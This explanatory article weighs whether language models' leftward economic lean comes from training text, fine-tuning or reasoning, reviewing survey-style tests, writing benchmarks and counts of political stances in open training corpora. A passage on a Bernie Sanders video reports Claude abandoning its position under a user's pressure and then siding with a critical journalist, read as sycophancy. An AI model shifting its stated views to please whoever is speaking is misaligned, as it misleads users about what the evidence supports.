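# Why language models criticise capitalism: training data, fine-tuning or reasoning

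## What are the three explanations, and how do they differ?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. These models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and many of them lean towards the political left when they answer questions about the economy. In June 2026, Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the Washington Post had put more than two dozen political questions to several chatbot models. The model behind ChatGPT endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which the government pays for treatment in place of private insurers. The Post had given it no political instructions, only a 30-word limit and a few style rules. OpenAI said it could not replicate the results.

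A language model that criticises capitalism may be echoing the text it learned from. The later training that turned it into an assistant may also have pushed it towards that view. Or it may have reached this view by reasoning, in which case its conclusion deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's. These explanations correspond to different steps in making a chatbot.

### From raw text to chatbot

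Developers start with pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or forum thread, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

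Prediction of this kind takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs some model of Barack Obama to continue his speeches well, and some model of the people in a forum discussion to continue that. They call these simulated characters personas. By the same logic, a base model can continue a Marxist pamphlet and then a defence of free trade. Because it has no single persona, its "lean" can only be a tendency across many continuations.

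All later training is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations with the answers they want, and it learns to predict those answers much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. In preference tuning, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes similar answers more likely. Some developers first train a reward model on these choices to score new answers in place of human judges. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, often on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. These models often write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer.

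Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, and released the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that initial pretraining for the larger version used about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two much smaller stages followed, one to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering and one to prepare the model for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days in total, and fine-tuning took about nine. The length of a stage is a poor measure of its influence, since the manner that users meet comes largely from fine-tuning. The team also deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's data to prepare it for fine-tuning, so even a base model may have been trained on a good deal of text that sounds like an assistant.

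Once the chatbot is in use, it receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer, followed by the user's messages. These change the text that the model has to continue, but not the model itself. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a system prompt that tells Claude to be even-handed on politics, and the company found that such instructions can substantially change its answers.

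### What counts as criticising capitalism

Capitalism has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) gives one that many would accept, in which private owners hold the productive assets and make most of the investment decisions, workers sell their labour for wages, markets allocate resources, and firms produce for profit. Historians can object that each of these features is very old. Other scholars, including the philosopher Nancy Fraser, treat capitalism as a whole social order that depends on unpaid care work, nature and stable political institutions. A model that mentions unpaid care work when asked to define capitalism may therefore be repeating an academic definition, but a grader could easily score its answer as an attack on capitalism. The narrower, economic definition is more useful for sorting models' answers.

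Neoliberalism is a more specific doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neoliberalism* (2021), which draws on Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and James Buchanan, describes it as favouring robustly liberal and capitalist institutions, a constitutionally limited democracy and a modest welfare state. Neoliberal economics is the economic part of this doctrine. Its supporters favour private property and competitive markets, and are suspicious of extensive regulation, high public spending and government attempts to manage the business cycle. The word "neoliberalism" is also used as a "political swearword", a phrase the entry quotes from the historian Quinn Slobodian, so a test question about "neoliberalism" may draw criticism that a question about the same policies under a neutral name would not.

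Economic lean means whether a model's answers favour markets or state intervention. It excludes answers on social questions such as abortion or policing, because a model can lean more strongly on one kind of question than the other. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that pretrained models leaned more strongly on social issues than on economic ones. A report that a model is "left-leaning" overall may therefore be based mostly on its answers to social questions.

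A left economic lean is also far weaker than opposition to capitalism. Two sample statements in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test from Promptfoo, which makes software for checking language models, show the difference. Many people who are content with capitalism would agree that wealthy individuals should pay significantly higher taxes, whereas disagreeing that free market capitalism is the best economic system is a judgement about capitalism itself. The test has 2,500 statements, and the model must respond to each with one clear sentence of agreement or disagreement. This is a forced-choice format, so the model cannot give both sides.

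What the user asked for also matters. A model that explains Marx's view that employers extract surplus value from workers is describing a critique. If it writes an essay against private ownership of industry because a student requested one, it is arguing on request. It volunteers a critique when, without being asked, it offers the verdict as its own or gives only the case against markets. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts these two unrequested behaviours as bias, calling them "personal political expression" and "asymmetric coverage". Anthropic similarly says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions but should make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks.

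An essay written on request is weak evidence that a model leans one way. The evidence is stronger if the same model writes a worse essay for the other side, which is why Anthropic tests its models with pairs of opposed requests. Forced-choice answers are hard to classify. The model states a position, but only because the format allows no other way to comply.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

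According to the data explanation, models absorb an economic lean from the text they are trained on. The 2023 study of pretraining data suggested a version of this in which older models had learned largely from books and newer ones from the web, where text tends to be more liberal in the libertarian sense. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the more recent models it tested landed in the economically left and socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. It calls training data the likely cause, partly because the models differed so little from one another. This is only a plausible guess, because companies share fine-tuning methods as well as web pages, and similar fine-tuning could just as well have made the models similar.

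If the training-data explanation is right, base models should already have a political lean before fine-tuning, and models trained on different corpora should lean differently. A model should also take its firmest positions on the same issues as its training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the stances in training documents with those that models express.

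According to the fine-tuning explanation, models acquire the lean after their initial training on text, from example conversations, the judgements of people who compare answers, or goals that the company sets. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes a comparison of nine models with American opinion polls. Models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of less educated, lower-income or conservative people, while models with additional training on human feedback tended towards those of liberal, better educated and richer people. This shift is what the explanation predicts, but the polls covered many subjects besides economics, and the models are now several generations old.

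The right test of the fine-tuning explanation is to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. If a lean appears or reverses between the two, something in fine-tuning must have caused it. Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that relatively cheap fine-tuning on slanted text can push a model to the left, centre or right, but this doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning does.

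According to the reasoning explanation, a model criticises a market arrangement because the evidence and arguments it has encountered support the criticism. This is easiest to check where economists have measured an effect, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. Even then, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) warns that a user may mistake an answer for a summary of the research when it partly reflects a default expectation the model absorbed in training.

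If a model's criticism of capitalism comes from reasoning, its answer should change when the evidence changes, whether the new evidence favours markets or counts against them. The answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its substance, though an answer based on fixed prejudice would too. Many economic questions have no purely factual answer. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whom Schaul interviewed, said that answering most political questions requires adding one's values to the facts. A model that reasons flawlessly about the effects of a wealth tax still needs a view of how much equality is worth, which has to come from something other than its reasoning about those effects.

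| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Base models already lean, and the lean follows the corpus | Base models show no lean, or models from very different corpora lean alike |
| Fine-tuning | The lean appears or changes direction between base and tuned model | Base and tuned model lean the same way and equally far |
| Reasoning | Answers follow evidence and argument in either direction and survive rewording | Answers ignore new evidence, or flip when only the wording changes |

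The tests give less clear results in practice than in the table. Rozado found base models close to the political centre on questionnaires but mildly left of it on three other measures. Rozado suspects that the questionnaires are at fault, because base models often answer them incoherently and incoherent answers average out near the middle. A score near the centre may therefore not mean that a base model has no lean.

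### More than one can be true

More than one of these explanations may be right. Rozado's other measures show base models leaning slightly left and tuned models leaning further left, which would fit a lean that starts in the data and grows in fine-tuning. The mix of causes may also vary by subject, so an explanation that works for social questions may fail for economic ones. In the Olmo 3 data, the study of political content found stronger stances in the fine-tuning material than in the pretraining text on most policy issues. Liberal economic policy was the only issue on which the pretraining text had the stronger stance.

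Marks and colleagues give a reason to doubt that data and fine-tuning are fully separate causes. On their account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is a clue to what sort of character would give that answer. Developers could therefore reward only careful, considerate replies and still end up with a political lean, if the writers in the pretraining data who sound careful and considerate also tend to favour redistribution. The lean would show up only after fine-tuning, though its content came from the data. Whether this happens would have to be tested, but it would make comparisons between base and fine-tuned models harder to interpret. Reasoning can also overlap with the other two causes, since a model may argue competently from premises that its training supplied.

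The setting of the conversation can also change an answer while the model stays the same. In March 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a video in which he questioned Claude about data collection. *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026), a piece on the conservative news site RedState, quotes Claude's reply when Sanders asked why companies gather so much personal information: "Money, Senator, it's fundamentally about profit". Sanders then raised a moratorium on new data centres, but Claude preferred targeted rules on data. When Sanders objected that the industry's political spending would block any such rules, Claude called its earlier answer naive and supported the moratorium.

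Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) treats the reversal as plain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. To demonstrate this, its writer told Claude that he was preparing a critical article about the video, and Claude criticised the senator's leading questions and defended Anthropic's business model. Sycophancy is the more likely explanation, but the exchange does not settle the question, because Sanders gave Claude a reason as well as pressuring it, and a good reasoner may change its mind when it hears a good reason. To test this, an equally insistent user would have to give Claude an equally strong reason to oppose the moratorium and see whether it changed its position as much.

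OpenAI's tests suggest that charged liberal wording pulls models further from neutral than charged conservative wording does. The company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Its models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and drifted on charged ones. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports that the work a model is given can matter too, based on models that had to redo adequate work repeatedly. A researcher comparing a base model with a tuned one therefore has to keep the setting constant, which is hard when only the tuned model follows instructions.

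## Do language models really criticise free markets?

Language models usually give left-of-centre answers to economic questions when a test makes them take sides. When asked for an essay or a briefing instead, many newer models are far more balanced. Few tests score economic questions separately from social ones. The available results are consistent with a preference for taxed and regulated markets, and give little reason to think that models reject capitalism.

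### Agree or disagree

Researchers have often tested language models with the Political Compass, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Its main advantage is the separate economic scale, because a single left-right score can hide whether a difference is economic or social. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed models, whose developers keep the model files private, were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open ones. A single scale would have shown only that the closed models were further left.

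*The Hidden Bias* gives economic scores for eight models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Gemini, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. The models could only agree or disagree with each statement. The scale runs from −1, for a model that agrees with every left-wing statement and rejects every right-wing one, to +1 for the reverse. The models scored between −0.57 and −0.92, and each leaned further on the economic scale than on the social one.

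A forced choice can turn a slight preference into an extreme score, so scores this close to −1 don't necessarily indicate radical views. Suppose a model slightly favours state intervention on each of twenty statements. It will choose the left-wing answer every time and score −1, the same as a committed communist would. In an essay, the same model might give both sides nearly equal space.

The Compass has other weaknesses. The people who run it don't publish how they score each statement, so *The Hidden Bias* relies on its own labels of left and right, made with help from language models. A score of zero doesn't necessarily match the political centre of any real country. Some statements are also hard to reject. Plenty of free traders would agree, for example, that economic globalisation should primarily serve humanity rather than multinational companies. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025),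 in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, address this problem with item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing that allows for some items being harder to agree with than others.

Answers also change when the substance of the question stays the same. In *The Hidden Bias*, GPT-4.1-mini moved about 0.49 points to the right on economics when it took the test in Czech, but stayed left of centre. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to pick one of the Compass's multiple-choice options, as most earlier research had required. Answers also varied with how the researchers forced the choice and with small rewordings of the statements.

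More recently, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found the same weakness, but also that a model choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing option preferred the left-wing one whichever came first. The model picked the left-wing option 78% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second. Judges who saw each option on its own rated the left-wing and right-wing texts about equally extreme, so the model's preference is not explained by the left-wing options being milder.

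Models also tend to lean the same way on different questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Compass partly by citing Rozado's earlier finding that models lean in a consistent direction across many political tests. This is a fair defence of the direction of the results but not of their size, because all forced-choice tests can exaggerate a small preference in the same way.

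### Open questions

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and let the models answer in their own words. They then asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from neutral.

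Democrats also saw a left slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, though they rated it as milder than Republicans did. This suggests that the result doesn't just reflect Republicans' own politics. The pattern held when the team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They put Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, furthest to the left, although Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI.

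Human raters can notice what an answer leaves out. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw its answer as left-leaning. But perceived slant is an imperfect measure, and Hall accepts that a factually correct answer may not look neutral. The overall ratings are also weak evidence of slant on markets in particular, because the topics ranged from school vouchers to transgender rights and birthright citizenship.

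The Washington Post took its test questions from this research but set a tighter word limit than the original study, at 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer took a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Schaul reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

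The Post asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable, so the word limit is a bigger worry than chance. Thirty words hardly leave room for a position and a counterargument, and an Anthropic spokesman objected that Claude normally has more space for context. A later replication using the Post's instructions found roughly the same 80% share of left-only answers for ChatGPT's model. That share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions.

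Some questions also made a left-leaning score almost unavoidable. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Every model except Gemini argued only against conquest, which counted as left-leaning, though most conservatives would say the same. A question about banning labour unions has a similar problem, since few people on the American right want a ban.

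The scoring could also miss a real lean, because a model that described both sides of every dispute and then always recommended the left-wing policy would count as balanced. When the replication excluded the fringe questions and counted even slight preferences, about 73% of the answers from ChatGPT's model still favoured the left, though only about one in ten took a solidly left-wing position. The Post's 80% therefore overstates how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use, but a milder lean remains after the corrections.

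### Ordinary writing tasks

People ask chatbots for help with an essay, a speech or a post more often than they ask them to agree or disagree with a slogan. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such writing requests. It combines 3,916 templates from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues, one of which is capitalism. Another language model then grades each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". An essay that praised capitalism but mentioned some risks would count as "mostly pro".

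Even though these requests named no side, the models often took one. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently for or against 111 of the 212 issues. Some of that is unobjectionable, because the issues include domestic violence and racism. The researchers could compare the texts with American voters' views on 20 issues, and on 17 of these all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. The 20 issues include same-sex marriage and the death penalty, and the comparison does not report economic policy separately.

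*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same method to Sweden's September 2026 election. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, gave 77 writing tasks on each of 107 political issues to six models: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok. Most of the issues were proposals from popular Swedish voter guides. The team worded every request in three ways (neutral, in favour and against), which produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

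In response to neutral requests, GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues. This differs greatly from the Post's result for ChatGPT, although both teams tested OpenAI models from the middle of 2026. The language, questions, scoring and text length all differed. The Swedish study allowed texts of up to about a thousand tokens, enough for several paragraphs.

Bruinsma and colleagues then scored each model on every proposal from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support) and measured its distance from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but the gaps between parties were too small to be statistically significant, and Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*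 (2026) summarises the findings, with Grok as the exception because of its texts on migration, crime and gender.

This result is good evidence that the models don't campaign for one party, but weaker evidence that they hold centrist views. The "neutral" requests could invite agreement, for example by asking for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues when the request was neutral. The issues include both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax", so a model that argued for every proposal it was given would end up somewhere in the middle without having any economic view.

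The distance measure makes cautious models look closest to the parties with the mildest answers, whatever those parties stand for. The voter guides record a party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every question, which would put it one point away from a party that answered every question mildly and two points away from a party that answered every question strongly. All the distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92, within the range of 1 to 2 that perfectly balanced texts would produce.

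The 107 issues include 16 on the economy, taxes and labour from the voter guides, but Bruinsma and colleagues report no separate score for them. The largest differences they found between models concern other subjects. For instance, Grok was much more supportive than the others of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change much while politics in Washington shifted. Neither finding shows what Grok would write about markets.

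In the Swedish study, every model complied with at least 97% of requests for a text against a proposal, while compliance with requests for a text in favour ranged from 83% to 93%.

### Left of what?

An answer that is left-wing in one country may be ordinary in another. Single-payer health care divides the American parties, while Sweden already funds most of its health care through taxes. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that such differences help explain why models that resemble Democrats in American tests don't stand out on the left in Sweden. Results in Denmark were similar. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, and all of the models came out at or left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

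*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' responses with parties' parliamentary votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. It then places the models on the scales that political scientists use to rate parties, which separate economics from social and cultural questions. In the Dutch data, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The paper calls this range centre-left because the parties in it include the social-liberal D66 and the alliance of Greens and Labour, though the range also straddles the middle of the scale. In the Spanish data, the models scored slightly further to the right.

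This result is much milder than the scores near −1 on the Political Compass, and it is probably the better guide to how far left the models are. Parties have to combine their economic policies within budgets and win elections with them, so closeness to a party is better evidence of a workable position than agreement with a list of slogans. The comparison still depends on which motions came to a vote, and parliaments in market economies spend far more time on tax rates and benefits than on whether private companies should exist.

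### The charge of neoliberalism

Critics on the left accuse chatbots of the opposite bias. They say chatbots repeat neoliberal assumptions by treating private ownership, competition and growth as given and discussing only how to soften their effects. When asked about workers who lose their jobs to automation, such a chatbot might recommend retraining and better unemployment benefits without discussing who should own the machines.

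This charge draws on an older argument against neutrality. Schaul notes that many scholars regard a middle position as a position like any other, and one that tends to benefit the stronger side. Hall told Harrison that models which aim for neutrality could reinforce the status quo. Neither was discussing capitalism specifically, but capitalism is the status quo in a market economy. On this view, even a careful comparison of the arguments for a 40% and a 50% top tax rate assumes a capitalist system.

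This criticism has some merit, because an answer can favour none of the options in a question and still rely on the question's assumptions. Tests that count left and right arguments would not detect this. But an answer that doesn't attack capitalism doesn't necessarily support it, since someone who asks about tax rates usually wants an answer about tax rates. Questions about ownership itself would provide better evidence, as would open questions about the causes of poverty or unemployment, where a model has to select which explanations to mention.

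The complaints from right and left can both be accurate, because the two sides judge chatbots by different standards. When a chatbot endorses higher taxes on the wealthy, a free-market economist hears a criticism of markets, while a socialist may hear a proposal to repair capitalism, not replace it. Even single-payer health care, the most interventionist economic position Schaul lists for ChatGPT, replaces private health insurance but leaves the rest of the economy in private hands.

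The Swedish distances fit this reading. All six models were further from the socialist Left Party than from the Moderates, who favour a market economy. Claude's distances were 1.72 from the Left Party and 1.60 from the Moderates, and Grok's were 1.92 and 1.49. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures combine economics with every other subject, and the measure will exaggerate the Left Party's distance if that party gives strong answers more often than the Moderates do. The Dutch results, which use a cleaner economic scale, also support this reading. They place the models near parties that want to regulate and tax markets but have no plans to abolish them.

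One could test this directly by asking the same model about both boundaries. The two Promptfoo statements quoted earlier come close to such a test. A model that favours regulated capitalism should agree that the wealthy ought to pay significantly higher taxes and that free market capitalism is the best economic system, though perhaps with some hesitation over the word "free". A consistent socialist would reject the statement about capitalism, and a strict free-marketeer would reject the one about taxes.

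The texts that Bruinsma and colleagues collected could support a fuller version of the test. They include proposals for a wealth tax and higher taxes on capital, which many supporters of capitalism accept. They also include proposals to return pharmacies to state ownership, put all universities under the state and ban dividends in tax-funded schools and care. If the models' answers favoured the taxes but were hesitant about state ownership, both complaints would have a basis. Because the answers tended to support whatever proposal the models received, the test would also need the reverse of each proposal, such as keeping pharmacies private.

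## Does the text that models learn from lean against free markets?

The text that language models learn from leans against free-market policies. In the open corpora researchers have examined, documents opposing such policies outnumber those supporting them by roughly two or three to one. This could explain why models favour taxed and regulated markets. It is a much weaker explanation for outright hostility to capitalism, because the political party texts that models predict most easily come from mainstream social democrats.

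### Counting left and right

The evidence comes from a few models whose developers released their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and three colleagues made a detailed count of the political content in the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (an older research model from the non-profit EleutherAI). The datasets do not overlap, so a lean in all of them could not come from a shared dataset, although much of the text in each comes from the web.

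The team drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other corpora, excluding code, mathematics and text that was not in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions defined the left as Democratic or progressive views and the right as Republican or conservative ones, and listed phrases that signal a slant, such as "corporate welfare" and "job creators". If only one model found a slant, the team counted the document as slanted. If the models disagreed about the direction, the team used Gemma's label.

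| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations (Olmo 3) | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
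| Compared answers (Olmo 3) | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, but only about 5% of the pretraining documents lean either way. The share of political material in the fine-tuning data is about half that, but this material is far more one-sided. Much of it has little to do with economics, since its frequent themes include stereotypes, diversity and sustainable living.

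The classifiers miss some slanted documents and wrongly flag some neutral ones. On news articles that people had already labelled, they found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On web documents, they found 89% and 81%. Because they miss more left-leaning text, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. But they also labelled about 14% of the neutral news articles as slanted. The error rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since most have nothing to do with politics. Still, neutral documents make up about 95% of the pretraining samples, so if the classifiers wrongly flagged even 1% of them, those errors would make up more than a sixth of the documents counted as slanted.

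Ceron and her colleagues also checked the result against the websites that the documents came from. In Dolma 3, left-leaning American news outlets supplied about 85% of the documents that the team could match to an outlet with a known slant. However, the list of outlets contained 74 left-leaning ones and only 20 right-leaning ones. The check was also not fully independent of the classifiers, because it covered only documents that they had already marked as slanted.

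A count of left- and right-leaning documents is a poor guide to the economic views in a corpus. When the team grouped the documents by topic, the distinctively left-leaning topics covered minority rights, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing. The distinctively right-leaning topics included markets and taxation, along with gun laws and Christianity. A corpus with two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one could therefore still contain plenty of arguments for free markets.

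### The score for free-market policy

To measure views on particular policies, Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policy positions. One of them was "liberal economic policy", which the team defined as "free markets, deregulation, privatization, competition". The stance score for a policy is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. A score of +1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. Neutral documents do not count.

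In the Pile, 611 documents supported free-market economic policy and 1,680 opposed it, a score of −0.47. RefinedWeb scored −0.49. Every pretraining and fine-tuning dataset that the team examined leaned the same way. The Pile's documents leaned against free-market policy almost as strongly as they leaned towards civil rights and minority protections (+0.51). They also tended to support a larger welfare state (+0.37) and oppose budget cuts and spending restraint (−0.47).

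This is direct evidence that the training text leans left on economics as well as on social questions. But the score records only which side a document takes, so an article in favour of stricter rules for banks counts as much as a call to nationalise them. Even the side can be hard to judge, because someone who wants the government to break up a monopoly is arguing for both regulation and competition. GPT-5.4 mini's precision on this issue was 73%, slightly below its average across the eight issues.

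The paper says liberal economic policy is the only issue on which the pretraining data have a stronger stance than the fine-tuning data. If so, pretraining would be a more likely source of models' economic views than of their social ones. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The team tested only whether the fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance, not whether the pretraining data did. In its published counts, whose labels refer to data for the earlier Olmo 2, the scores are −0.46 for the four pretraining corpora combined, −0.42 for the example conversations and −0.55 for the preference data. The score for the example conversations is based on only 152 documents.

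A safer reading is that opposition to free-market policy is about equally strong in the data from every training stage. The fine-tuning data are clearly more one-sided than the pretraining data on welfare and civil rights. Markets are still unusual, because the fine-tuning data seem to add little to the slant already in the web text.

### Do models share the slant of their data?

For comparison, Ceron and colleagues gave the models 239 statements from voter guides in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They varied the wording and instructions and repeated each question, which produced 2,160 answers per statement. They used these answers to calculate each model's stance on the same eight policies, again from −1 to +1. Like their training documents, the models mostly opposed liberal economic policy.

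The team then measured the correlation between each model's eight stances and those of its training data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of stances rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The average was 0.88, and Olmo 3's base model was already above 0.9. Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, had the weakest correlation, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

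Each correlation is calculated from only eight data points, so the margins of error are wide. For Falcon 2, the estimate is 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing, so any left-leaning model will tend to match any left-leaning corpus. By the published counts, a model that took the left-wing side of all eight issues with equal strength would correlate with the Pile's stances at about 0.90, even though its answers would not vary with how strongly the data leaned on each issue. The average of 0.88 therefore shows little more than that the data and the models lean in the same direction.

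The correlations also cannot show that a model learned its views from its own corpus in particular. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match Olmo 3's data about as well as its own. The corpora are too similar to test whether politically different text produces different views. The paper says that its correlations do not establish cause.

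A study of court cases has more data points but a similar weakness. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether they agreed with 32 US Supreme Court decisions, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court. The answers of two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the ratings for Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. Most of the models' answers did not correlate significantly with American public opinion.

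But six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data are unknown. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly even with the corpora closest to its training data. Xu and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B to rate the documents and tested it as well, so any slant it has could affect both sides of that comparison. Their results support a general resemblance between models and web text, though views on abortion do not reliably predict views on markets.

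### Which parties' texts are easiest to predict?

Base models do not answer questionnaires reliably, but their ability to predict a text is easy to measure. The usual measure is perplexity. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the one that actually comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual tokens gives P, the probability of the whole text. For a text of L tokens,

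perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P)

A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Because pretraining trains a model to predict text, writing that resembles a large part of the training data should usually have low perplexity.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) applied this idea to party programmes and parliamentary speeches. They tested five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, along with their fine-tuned versions. To compare party families across languages, they used a related measure, bits of information per character. They also matched text lengths, because longer texts are easier to predict.

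In each of ten languages, the researchers ranked five families of parties by how well a model predicted their programmes, from 0 points for the worst-predicted family to 4 for the best. A model that treated all families alike would average 2.0 for each. In the base models, social democrats scored highest, at 3.0 to 3.3, followed by conservatives at 2.4 to 2.6. Socialist and other left parties were close to neutral, at 1.8 to 2.2, and liberal parties were slightly lower, at 1.6 to 1.9. Nationalist and radical-right parties scored lowest, at 0.4 to 0.7.

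The programmes of conservative parties were easier to predict than those of socialist parties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models absorbed Marxism from the web. If Marxist writing had dominated their training text, we would expect socialist programmes to be among the easiest to predict. Prediction also did not get steadily worse from left to right. Familiarity with large mainstream parties seems to explain the pattern better, and speeches in the European Parliament support that reading. The centre-left and centre-right groups had almost identical perplexities, and both were easier to predict than the radical left, the greens or the liberals. One Qwen base model had a perplexity of 14.2 for both of the main groups and 17.2 for members who belonged to no group.

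Lerner and Yvon emphasise that, in Portugal, models predicted text from the centre-left Socialist Party well and text from both the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega badly. However, their figures show that all five base models predicted the Portuguese Communist Party's parliamentary speeches almost as well as the Socialists', or slightly better. They predicted the speeches of the free-market Iniciativa Liberal less well, but predicted its programmes and the Communists' about equally well. Models may therefore have learned some communist rhetoric well, even though they do not predict left-wing party programmes in general unusually well.

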